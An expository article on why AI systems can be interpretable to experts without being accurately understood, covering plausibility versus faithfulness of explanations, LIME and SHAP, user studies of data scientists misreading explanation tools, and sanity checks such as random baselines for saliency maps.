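# When an AI system is interpretable to experts but not accurately understood

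## What "interpretable" means and why it does not guarantee correct understanding

Interpretability is the degree to which people can make sense of an AI system's internal parts, the states it passes through, or the answers it gives. Researchers mostly study neural networks, the type of program behind current language models, translation software and image classifiers. Some want to fix models that fail, and others want to be able to tell loan applicants why they were refused. But people can make sense of a system and still be wrong about it. For example, an engineer may notice that one part of a network responds to photographs of dogs, label it a dog detector and convince every colleague, when the part actually responds to the lawns behind most of the dogs.

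### How a neural network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. An image classifier, for instance, takes in the brightness of each pixel and outputs a score for each possible label. Many simple units, or neurons, connect the input to the output. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, which is the strength of that connection, and adds up the results. In the simple version that Fleisher describes in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), the unit sends a signal only if the sum exceeds a threshold. For example, a unit might have two incoming connections, with weights of 2 and −1, and a threshold of 1. Inputs of 3 and 4 give 2 × 3 − 4 = 2, so the unit sends a signal. If the second input rises to 6, the sum drops to 0 and the unit sends nothing.

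The units form layers, and each layer passes its results to the next. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. A layer's activation is the list of numbers it computes for one input, so it changes with the input, while the weights stay fixed. A feature is a property, such as fur or a French word, that researchers think the network represents somewhere in its activations.

A training procedure sets the network's weights by running it on a large set of examples and adjusting them when the output is wrong. Some networks already had hundreds of billions of connections in 2020. As a result, developers often cannot tell what a given unit contributes to recognising a cat, even though they can print out every weight and know exactly what each unit does with its inputs.

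They can, however, experiment by intervening, which means changing an internal value of the network and observing what happens to the output. The idea goes back to the philosopher James Woodward, whose account of causation Fleisher uses. On that account, X is a cause of Y if a surgical change to X produces a specific change in Y across a variety of circumstances. If the engineer's unit is a dog detector, then forcing its value to zero should make the network worse at finding dogs, whether or not they are on lawns.

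### Two definitions of "interpretable"

The word "interpretable" has no agreed definition, and how surprising a wrong interpretation is depends on which one a writer uses.

In *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, a survey of explanation in logic-based AI, Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) call a system interpretable to someone who can assign meaning to its "components and internal representations". They write this as a mapping from a representation M in the system to M′, the interpreter's mental model of M. They describe the meaning as subjective and do not require M′ to match M. The engineer who sees a dog detector has such a mental model, and so does a colleague who looks at the same unit and sees a lawn detector. Under this definition, the unit is interpretable to both of them even though at least one is wrong, so interpretability does not guarantee correct understanding.

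Biran and Cotton (2017), in *Explanation and justification in machine learning*, use a stricter definition, under which systems are interpretable if "their operations can be understood by a human" (quoted in Rogha, 2023, *Explain to Decide*). In ordinary speech, understanding something implies being right about it, so someone with a false theory of how a clock works does not understand the clock. By this definition, an interpretable system that experts misunderstand starts to sound like a contradiction.

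Interpretability does not guarantee correct understanding, because Biran and Cotton's criterion concerns what people *can* understand. A system can meet that criterion even if everyone who has studied it so far has misunderstood it, just as a solvable crossword may be full of wrong answers. Applying the criterion also requires someone to judge whether people have understood the system, and the usual evidence is that an explanation satisfies people who know the field. How good that evidence is depends partly on psychology and partly on whether understanding requires truth, which philosophers dispute.

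Doshi-Velez and Kim, whom Rogha also quotes, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms, which mostly concerns presentation. Gilpin and colleagues judge an explanation separately on whether people can follow it and on whether it describes the mechanics accurately, which they call completeness. Fleisher agrees with Biran and Cotton and defines an interpretable model as one that the relevant person can understand sufficiently well.

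Here, a system is *interpretable* to a group of people if they can assign meaning to its parts, states or outputs, whether or not that meaning is correct. It is *accurately understood* when people can explain it in a way that matches what it computes, closely enough to predict its behaviour on new inputs and under intervention. Work in philosophy supports requiring prediction. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, treats understanding as an ability, above all the ability to answer correctly what would have happened if things had been different. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, likewise define understanding through human abilities.

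### Plausibility and faithfulness

The same distinction applies to evaluating single explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. They complain that many researchers measure plausibility but present the results as evidence of faithfulness.

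An explanation can be both faithful and plausible. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, describe a classifier that labelled pictures as horses because of a copyright watermark that many horse pictures carried. A heat map, which colours the pixels that influenced the output, would be faithful if it marked the watermark, and anyone who saw it would understand the problem at once. Some studies, however, measure plausibility by agreement with what human annotators would have marked, and the map would fail that test because people don't use watermarks to recognise horses. A printout of every weight in the network is as faithful as a description can be, but it convinces nobody.

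Jacovi and Goldberg point to systems whose explanations are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. In these systems, a separate text generator learns from human-written explanations to produce a sentence about each decision. Its training favours sentences like those a person would have written, but does not tie them to the computation behind the decision. An explanation can also be neither plausible nor faithful, like a heat map over a film review that marks commas at random.

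Those random commas come from their thought experiment about a system that marks random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon trust the answers with the better-looking maps, and they make better decisions. The maps are useful, but none of them accurately describes what the model did. So an improvement in users' performance, which researchers on human-computer interaction often use to measure how good an explanation is, is not evidence that the explanation is faithful.

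Of the four combinations, the plausible but unfaithful explanation is the dangerous one. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation shows how the model actually reached the prediction. People act on an explanation that looks right, when they would have questioned an absurd one, and in this case the consequences are legal. Reading more carefully would not reveal the fault to the judge or anyone else, because people who knew how the model worked well enough to check the explanation would not need it. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness. They apply the same rule to models that designers advertise as "inherently interpretable", and treat that label as a claim that needs proof.

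*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) found that faithfulness does not guarantee correct understanding either. It studied text classifiers in which a selector highlights some of the words and a predictor sees only those words. Researchers in the area accept such highlights as faithful because the predictor provably had no other input. But the selector could in principle choose the answer itself and encode it in the highlights, for example by highlighting the start of the text for one answer and the end for the other. To test whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier on only the positions of the highlights. It recovered one model's decisions on film reviews 69 per cent of the time and another's 54 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This does not prove that the predictor used the positions,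 but a reader who takes the highlighted words to be the reasons for a decision may be misreading an explanation that researchers accept as faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every explanation to eventually fail a strict test of faithfulness, because an explanation is an approximation that leaves information out and will therefore diverge from the model on some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular task and region of inputs. That is sensible, but it leaves the contrast between convincing and correct explanations open to an objection. If all explanations are partly false, and some still help people understand, perhaps falsehood is not the problem.

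### Must an explanation be true?

Philosophers of science have traditionally held that an explanation must be true to provide understanding. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2019) describes this requirement, called factivity, as applying to both the statement of what happened and the statement that explains it. Without it, Ptolemy's astronomy and the phlogiston theory of burning would count as genuine explanations. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a man who believes that vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring. The man's explanation fits what he saw, but he does not understand why his house burned down.

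Critics of explainable AI apply the same standard to LIME, a widely used tool that explains single decisions. To explain a refused loan, LIME makes many copies of the application, changes details such as the salary or debt, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum of the features to the results, giving the most influence to the copies that most resemble the real application, and reports the features with the largest weights. The explanation is a formula that the model does not contain and that sometimes disagrees with the model's output. In a 2021 article that Fleisher quotes, Babic and colleagues call such explanations "fool's gold" and what people gain from them "ersatz understanding".

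Páez accepts that these explanations usually cannot meet the truth condition, but he thinks the fault lies with the condition. He argues that a true explanation requires access to the inner workings of the thing explained or to its full causal context, and that we cannot have this access with a deep network. Training involves random choices, the function may have millions of interdependent values, and even someone who examined all the weights could not trace a particular success or failure to a particular path. Part of this argument is weaker than it looks, because randomness in training affects which network is produced, but anyone who has the weights can then follow the computation for a given input number by number and intervene on it. We still lack a true account short enough for a person to hold in mind. That is a serious obstacle, but a more practical one than the impossibility "in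 principle" that Páez describes.

Páez's remedy is to aim for understanding and drop the truth condition. He thinks Pritchard's house fire example is persuasive only because it is so simple. An engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a collapsed bridge relies on a theory that is strictly false, but it would be perverse to deny that she can understand the collapse. Páez draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who calls such devices "felicitous falsehoods". An underground map gets the distances and the course of the tunnels wrong, which helps passengers understand the network better. For Elgin, a representation need only be "true enough", meaning either close to the truth or wrong in ways that do not matter for its purpose.

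The standard scientific example of an idealization, a deliberately false simplification, is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its amount n and temperature T, with R a constant. Its derivation treats the molecules as if they never interacted, though they do. Fleisher argues that LIME's formula idealizes the network in the same way that the gas law idealizes a gas. He names three signs that a falsehood is an idealization rather than a mistake. It makes the model simple enough to follow, it shows which factors make no difference by setting their influence to zero, which is obviously false, and it isolates the causal pattern that interests the user. LIME does this when it works. In one well-known case, a classifier reliably told wolves from huskies, and LIME's output showed that it did so by the snow in the background. This was a crude summary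 of a large computation, but the developers who read it learned something true and important.

A defender of factivity can reply that the false part of the gas law only adds convenience, and that any understanding the law gives comes from its true part, namely that the interactions hardly matter in a thin gas. This position is closer to Elgin's than it sounds, because even on her view the falsehoods must be harmless where they occur, and someone has to check whether they are.

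Fleisher's flagging works for the gas law because any competent physicist knows that molecules with no interactions are a fiction. A greyed-out patch in a LIME image is not so obviously a simplification, and most people will take it to mean that the network ignored that patch. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, makes the related objection that Fleisher shows what such tools aim to do but not that they succeed. Physicists can check the gas law's success against a more exact equation, usually written PV/nRT = 1 + B(n/V) + C(n/V)² + …, where B and C depend on the temperature and represent the effect of the interactions. When the gas is thin, n/V is small and the extra terms nearly vanish, so the simple law leaves out only interactions that make almost no difference.

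Sullivan's counterexample is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution from 2021. To save computation, the model let nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The cut-off later had to be removed because it shifted blame from motorways to farms. It was no more false than the assumption that molecules do not interact, but it mattered to the result.

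Sullivan proposes a corresponding check for AI explanations. If any of the features that an explanation marks as irrelevant are removed from the input, the model's decision must stay the same. In symbols, b(X − Y) = b(X), where b is the original model, X is the full set of features and Y is any subset of the supposedly irrelevant ones. She knew of no experimental test that captures this rule, although Jacovi and Goldberg had described a similar test, in which researchers erase the least relevant words of a text and see whether the decision stays the same. The indirect evidence she cites is unfavourable. In one comparison, the best explanation method only approached 85 per cent agreement with the model it explained, and LIME was often lower. Other researchers produced LIME explanations that hid the feature on which the decision most depended.

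This dispute gives us a workable way to distinguish simplification from error. A simplification comes with a statement of where it stops holding, and that statement proves correct when checked. Physicists, for example, can say that the gas law holds at low pressure and high temperature. Páez likewise requires users of any simple stand-in for a complex model to know where it is reliable and where it breaks down. The nitrogen case shows that the range must also cover the use. Even if its makers had stated its limit to the kilometre, the nitrogen model would still have been the wrong tool for dividing blame between farms and roads.

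By this standard, "it goes by the snow" is a good explanation. It holds for photographs like those in the training set, and it makes the risky prediction that the model will classify a husky in a snowfield as a wolf. The label "dog detector", with no stated range, is a poor explanation even before anyone proves it wrong, because nobody can tell whether a response to an empty lawn counts against it. Stating a range lets critics test an explanation, but incompatible explanations can sometimes fit all the evidence within the same range, a problem known as non-identifiability.

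### Why the feeling of understanding is weak evidence

People often stop testing an explanation when it feels right. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that this feeling is a poor guide. Charles Peirce compared accepting an explanation to a key turning in a lock, and Trout remarks that alchemists surely had the same feeling. Galen presumably had it when he attributed melancholy to black bile, and Ptolemy was sure that the order of day and night required an earth at the centre of the universe. Trout traces the feeling largely to overconfidence and hindsight bias. It can also accompany true theories, such as Darwin's, but in his view it is a valid cue to understanding only when the explanation is accurate, which is what the person with the feeling wants to find out.

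Ylikoski points out that Trout cites general research on overconfidence but no studies of explanation in particular. Critics have also attacked the methods of that general research. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) provide better evidence in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, where they tested explanation directly.

Rozenblit and Keil first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zip and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote out the mechanism step by step, as a causal chain without gaps, and rated their original understanding again. They then tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation, giving further ratings along the way. Ylikoski reports that the ratings dropped strongly over these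 steps and that many participants were shocked at how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil named the effect the illusion of explanatory depth. General overconfidence does not explain it, because people judged other kinds of knowledge more accurately. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, people overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

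Rozenblit and Keil suggested several causes, some of which apply well to neural networks. People who understand what a part is for feel that they also understand how it works. Someone who knows what brakes do may never notice that they don't understand the brake lines. "This unit detects dogs" is the same kind of high-level knowledge. It is also hard to test your own understanding when nobody knows in advance what a complete explanation would look like. And people seldom have to explain a mechanism in full, so they have few past failures to remind them of what they don't understand.

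Training in a subject does not obviously remove this illusion. *Understanding, fast and shallow* notes that researchers have found it in experts too, and user studies have found data scientists trusting explanation tools that they misread. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, argue that scientists mostly believe they understand more than they do, and that a model which predicts well strengthens this belief because successful prediction feels like knowledge of the cause. Their best example is Isaac Newton, who was asked in the 1690s which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable. He calculated the right answer, but his verbal explanation of it was wrong because the same reasoning would have given false answers to slight variants of the problem.

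Heck (2026) objects in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that all scientific explanations are incomplete, and that scientists who treat theirs as provisional are under no illusion. This is a fair point about incompleteness, but it does not cover Newton's explanation, which was mistaken. A variant of the problem would have exposed the mistake. Heck himself recommends formal models and predictions registered in advance for uncovering such errors.

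Ylikoski also points out that scientists working on an open question have no correct expert opinion to compare with their own, whereas Rozenblit and Keil's participants could read an expert's explanation of the zip at the end and see how far off they had been. For most large neural networks, nobody yet has a correct explanation that experts could check theirs against.

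## Data scientists who misread the interpretability tools they used

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists would misread a model. They planted faults in it so that they had correct answers to compare with the data scientists' readings. To choose the faults, they first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about what usually goes wrong in their work. They built six of these problems into a task, watched eleven data scientists attempt it, and then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning.

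The task used 1994 US census records, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each of the eleven participants received the data, a trained model, a printed tutorial and one of two interpretability tools, assigned at random. Six worked with a generalized additive model, or GAM, which people can read directly. The other five used SHAP, a program that explains the predictions of models too complicated to read, in this case a large collection of decision trees.

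### How the two tools explain a prediction

A GAM has a separate graph for each input and predicts by adding up the values on those graphs. The formula is g(y) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, where f₀ is a starting value, f₁ is the graph for the first input x₁, and g converts the predicted probability y to the scale on which the model adds. Suppose the starting value is −1 and a person's age adds 0.5, their education 0.9 and their working hours 0.2. The total is 0.6, which the usual conversion turns into a probability of about 65 per cent. Anyone with the graphs can do this sum by hand.

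SHAP explains a trained model's predictions from the outside. It takes the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for one person, and divides that difference among the inputs. To do this, it uses a formula from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings fairly among the players. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) used SHAP on a model of loan defaults whose average prediction was 32 per cent, so every explanation started from 32 per cent.

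Suppose such a model puts one applicant's risk at 72 per cent, and only two inputs matter, an unpaid debt and a low income. The model's average prediction is 32 per cent with neither input known, 52 per cent with only the debt known, and 42 per cent with only the income known. Revealing the debt first therefore adds 20 points, and the income then adds another 20. In the opposite order, the income adds 10 and the debt adds 30. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives the debt (20 + 30)/2 = 25 points and the income (20 + 10)/2 = 15. Adding these to the average gives the applicant's prediction, 32 + 25 + 15 = 72.

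With more inputs, SHAP averages over every possible order. The general formula for the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where d is the number of inputs, S runs through every group of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the average prediction when the model knows only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Ten inputs already make 1,024 groups, so programs often estimate the answer from a sample.

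The shares always add up correctly, but they leave out a lot. In the example, the debt and the low income reinforce each other, adding 40 points together but only 20 and 10 separately. A chart with bars of 25 and 15 does not show this. A reader might also assume that the prediction would fall by 15 points without the income figure, when it would fall by 20, from 72 to 52.

The result also depends on what replaces an input that is treated as unknown, since the model needs a number in every slot. A program can use zero, for instance, or values from other people's records. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight such versions of the calculation and found that they can divide the same prediction differently.

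### Six faults and eleven data scientists

Kaur and colleagues asked each participant ten questions about the data and the model, six of which concerned the planted problems.

| Problem | How it appeared in the task | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | An age of 38, the average, replaced the real age of 10 per cent of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Outdated data | A question asked whether a model of 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
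| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were separate categories | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Two inputs recorded the same facts about education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours came in bands such as 30–60 and 60–90 | 3 of 11 |
| Too few cases | A question asked how to improve the model on the basis of 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

The scoring was generous, because any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing counted as noticing a problem. Even so, the average participant noticed only 2.5 of the six problems. The two problems most people caught were ones an experienced data scientist could recognise without any tool. The other four required a critical look at how an input related to income, and participants caught them in only 11 of 44 chances. Yet they rated their confidence in their understanding of the displays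 at 5.6 out of 7.

For example, the false ages caused a spike in predicted income at exactly 38, which both tools displayed. One participant using a GAM said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another, using SHAP, ran a separate statistical test on the data, got the same result and said, "All's good!" That test could not have exposed the fault because it used the same corrupted data as the model.

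In both cases the display correctly showed that the model had learned to favour people aged 38, but the participants mistook this for a fact about income. Some also trusted the tools because they were popular. One admitted not fully understanding SHAP values but reasoned, "I figure they were showing SHAP values for a reason."

The study had only eleven participants and no comparison group without a tool, so it cannot establish whether the tools made anyone worse at finding faults. It does show that a faithful display and a tutorial were not enough for most of these professionals.

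### Rearranged labels

The survey tested whether people would notice a wrong explanation. Kaur and colleagues showed 97 of the 197 respondents displays with the input names rearranged, so that the least influential inputs appeared most important and vice versa. The other 100 saw the real displays.

Respondents who saw the rearranged names had less confidence in the model, which was sensible, since a bad model could have produced the same chart. But they rated the explanations just as reasonable as the other group did, and the model just as ready for use. Few people in either group voiced suspicion of the data, the model or the tool. Across the survey, about two-thirds rated the model as more ready than not. One respondent explained a rearranged SHAP display with a story about an educated, married man in full-time work, and concluded that the prediction "makes actual sense".

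Many respondents misunderstood the charts, although all of them had access to a tutorial. When Kaur and colleagues asked what the score axis meant, only 5.6 per cent described it accurately for the charts of single predictions, and 1.9 per cent for the other charts. Around half misunderstood the axis completely, often mistaking the score for the model's prediction.

Experience helped somewhat, but there were exceptions. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, although their confidence in the explanations was only slightly lower (a correlation of −0.17). A respondent with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while one with four years' experience saw no "red flags" in rearranged labels.

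### Explanations made of random numbers

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) borrowed the idea of a placebo from drug trials. They compared real explanations with a chart that looked the same but showed random importance scores, whereas rearranging the labels leaves the real scores in place.

Dinu and colleagues recruited 796 novices on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each participant saw charts for two models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings, and had to choose the one that would be more accurate in practice. One model had learned from listings in New York and the other from listings in Los Angeles. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was the right answer. The real explanations came from SHAP or from ridge and lasso regression, two simple models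 that predict with a weighted sum whose weights a reader can see directly.

When the models used 19 numerical inputs, people with the placebo, whose charts contained no information, chose correctly 49.5 per cent of the time. People with real explanations did only slightly better, at 53 to 55 per cent. With eight more inputs, SHAP users scored 69.5 per cent, but the placebo group's 60.2 per cent was higher than the scores of lasso users (54.3) and ridge users (46.7).

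Dinu and colleagues suggest a reason, though they did not test it. The screen also showed each model's error on the example, and choosing the model with the smaller error would have been right in six of the ten examples in this version and five of ten in the other. SHAP seems to help by almost 20 points compared with a coin toss, but by 9 compared with the placebo of random numbers. People who saw the exact weights of a simple model did worse than people who saw random numbers.

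Later placebo studies show that satisfaction is a poor measure of an explanation's value. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people who received useful explanations from an AI agent scored higher on puzzles than people who received empty ones, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. Placebos can also do harm, as in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), where people predicted an image classifier's decisions less accurately with uninformative heat maps than with no explanation.

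### Confidence before and after a test

Chromik and colleagues studied whether people who feel they understand a model from SHAP explanations can predict what it does. They ran a supervised study with 40 people from a university mailing list and another study with 107 online workers. Most participants in both said they had no practical knowledge of AI, so the results concern educated lay users.

The participants saw a table of 16 loan applications with the model's predictions. Red and blue shading marked the inputs that raised or lowered the risk. They could load more applications or invent their own. They then wrote down how they thought the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw the correct answers. After each step they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, as in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth.

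The online workers rated their understanding at 4.33 after seeing only the predictions, and at 4.75 after seeing the SHAP shading. Writing an explanation and answering the questions barely changed the rating. When they saw their results, it fell to 3.64, lower than before they saw the shading. They had answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The supervised group did little better, averaging 2.85.

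The drop in ratings does not by itself prove that SHAP misled people, since people naturally lower their rating after a bad result. It is more telling that they could get most of the questions wrong without noticing until someone showed them the answers. Data scientists can easily check their own understanding by writing down a prediction and then running the model.

### Readable models that disagree

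The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read, because a separate explanation of an opaque model may not match what the model does. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which Rudin co-wrote, repeats this preference but notes that nobody knows how to build large language models that way.

Kaur and colleagues' survey offers her some support. Respondents using a GAM read the charts more accurately, more confidently and with less mental effort than those using SHAP. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups were looking at different models, though the models were almost equally accurate.

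Several readable models can fit the same data about equally well and look very different. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) used different methods to train generalized additive models (GAMs) on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend. In one model, the graph for race was almost flat, which suggests that race made no difference. In another model of similar accuracy, race had a strong effect. The models also differed in whether the length of a defendant's stay in jail mattered.

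The flat graph came from a training method that always uses the most informative input next. A model trained this way can barely use race and still reproduce its effect through a related input, such as a postcode. A reader who checks the graph for race would then conclude that the model is fair, even though the bias remains through the related input. Chang and colleagues compared this model with one whose training method used each input in turn. The overall error differed by less than half a per cent, but the model with the flat graph had an error about 6 per cent higher for Asian defendants. That figure is uncertain because there were only 31 of them, but the pattern was similar in a much larger set of census records.

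Chang and colleagues also found a real case of the fault that Kaur and colleagues had planted. In hospital records that researchers use to predict deaths in intensive care, doctors had often not measured how well healthier patients absorbed oxygen. Someone had filled the gaps with the average value, 332. Two of the GAMs showed a sudden drop in risk at exactly 332, which an alert reader could have traced to the filled-in values. A third could fit only smooth curves, so it spread the drop over a wide range and underestimated the risk of patients whose measured values were between 300 and 600.

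None of this refutes Rudin's main point. Each graph shows exactly what its model adds to the prediction, and the sum of these contributions fully explains a defendant's score, whereas SHAP only summarizes how the model produced it. Readers go wrong when they treat the graph as a fact about defendants or patients, or assume that a flat line for race means race has no influence, even indirectly. *NODE-GAM* (2021), which introduced a GAM based on neural networks, warns that such graphs show associations and that any claim about causes needs a separate study. Knowing the model's arithmetic may be enough for a bank that must explain a refusal, but a doctor who wants to learn what puts patients at risk also needs evidence about causes.

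### Whether readers have improved since

Recent studies still find that explanations raise users' confidence more reliably than their accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had 37 analysts, some of them professional fraud reviewers, judge 3,735 cases with or without a SHAP-style explanation. None of the eight versions of the explanation reliably made their decisions more accurate, but with three of them, the odds that an analyst reported higher confidence rose by about half. The participants' knowledge of machine learning varied, so the result does not concern only experts in that field.

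Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied how correct the explanations were. They showed 200 graduates, about a third of whom had a technical background, a series of curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. One peak or valley in each curve determined its class, and a heat map was supposed to show which one. Participants who saw fully correct heat maps predicted 69 per cent of the AI's decisions. Those who saw heat maps in which only 70 per cent of the marked area was correct predicted 54 per cent, close to guessing, yet 40 per cent of them still agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Even among the 23 people with correct heat maps who predicted at least 80 per cent of the decisions, nine described the wrong pattern.

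*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) describes a remedy that looks promising. The nine lay people interviewed often made up an answer from what a display showed when it lacked the information they wanted, and further explanations did not reliably correct the mistake. In a larger study with 316 people, a chatbot that told them what the display could not show, and then offered a display that could, made them significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions.

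None of these newer studies tested whether machine-learning practitioners could tell right explanations from wrong ones when given a mix of both, so the 2020 experiment with rearranged labels remains the most direct evidence about experts. There are smaller signs that expertise is still not enough. In *FINCH* (2025), all the participants were very experienced in machine learning and knew SHAP well, but they all struggled with a chart of how inputs act in combination, which SHAP's shares don't show.

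Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had either not evaluated its faithfulness or assumed it. The most common check, which 15 respondents used, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge. This measures an explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness. For the classifier that identified wolves by the snow in the picture, the check would count against the true explanation, because no expert uses snow to tell wolves from huskies, and would favour a false explanation that pointed to the animal's ears.

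## Explanations that survive replacing learned values with random ones

Researchers can test an explanation method by running it on something that cannot contain what the method is meant to find, and seeing whether the method finds it anyway. This check does not depend on expert judgement, and it works even when nobody knows the right answer.

The best-known example comes from brain research. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling. Such a scan divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately for a change in signal while a photograph is shown. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed a common significance threshold (p < 0.001), and several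 of these formed a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

At that threshold, pure noise passes about one test in a thousand, so 8,064 tests should produce about eight false alarms. Neighbouring voxels also share much of their noise, so false alarms tend to cluster and look like an active brain region. Statisticians have long had ways to correct for running many tests. The simplest divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here would turn 0.05 into about 0.000006. Bennett and colleagues applied two less strict corrections, and no voxel passed either. Every major software package offered such corrections, but in the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that only 193 of 260 brain-scan papers in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage* had used one.

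The salmon experiment discredited one way of analysing brain scans, because a method that finds an explanation where none exists cannot show that one exists elsewhere. The corrected analysis of the same scan gave the right answer. *Go Figure*, a paper on images in neuroscience, criticises the common use of the salmon as proof that brain scanning itself is unreliable.

For AI systems, the equivalent of the salmon is a random baseline, which is the same analysis run on a system or tool whose learned values researchers have replaced with random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small demonstration with a copy of BERT, a Google language model, whose weights were all random, so it had learned nothing about language. The experimenters fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged its activations over each sentence, and looked for correlations between these averages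 and whether the review was positive or negative. They deliberately didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and a number of correlations passed p < 0.05. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off a network's activations, and it predicted the sentiment with some success.

A statistical correction would remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because it may not be due to chance. A network with random weights still turns "wonderful" and "terrible" into different numbers, and the probe can learn by itself which is which. Its accuracy shows that those numbers contain information about sentiment, but the review's text contains that information too. To find out whether training taught BERT anything about sentiment, researchers have to compare the probe's accuracy on the trained network with its accuracy on the random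 one, since both would be better than guessing.

### Two tests for saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map that rates each pixel of an image by its importance to a classifier's answer. The most direct version uses the gradient, ∂S/∂x, which measures how much the score S for a label changes when the pixel x changes slightly. If a classifier had only two pixels and computed S = 3x₁ − 2x₂, the map would be (3, −2). Different weights would produce a different map, as they should.

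Gradient maps of real networks look noisy, so researchers invented variants that look cleaner. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) suspected that people had been choosing among these variants by how appealing they looked, and devised two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random values. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layer of Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, then each layer below it in turn until no learned weights remained. At each step they drew the saliency map again and compared it with the original. They did the same with smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing.

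In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. On new images, it did no better than guessing. A map that explains how images relate to their labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels. Adebayo and colleagues compare the test to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random, where an explanation that stays the same cannot have been explaining the diagnosis.

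| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in the score for a small change in each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Combines the activations of the last layer that keeps the image's layout, weighted by their gradients | Passed |
| Guided BackProp | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided BackProp | Failed |
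| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's own value | Mixed |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients over versions of the image from blank to complete, then multiplies by the pixel's value | Mixed |

Guided BackProp produced some of the most attractive maps, and they barely changed no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. A map that showed a bird's outline for the trained network still showed it after the network could no longer recognise anything. The maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model.

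Adebayo and colleagues show how an explanation can outline an object even when the network has learned nothing. Many image networks slide a small filter across the picture, and each position either switches a unit on or leaves it off. In a patch of plain sky, neighbouring units are all in the same state, so the gradient is the same throughout the patch. At the edge of a bird's wing, the pattern of on and off units changes, and so does the gradient, even if the filters are random. Someone who expects the classifier to rely on the bird will then take the outline as confirmation.

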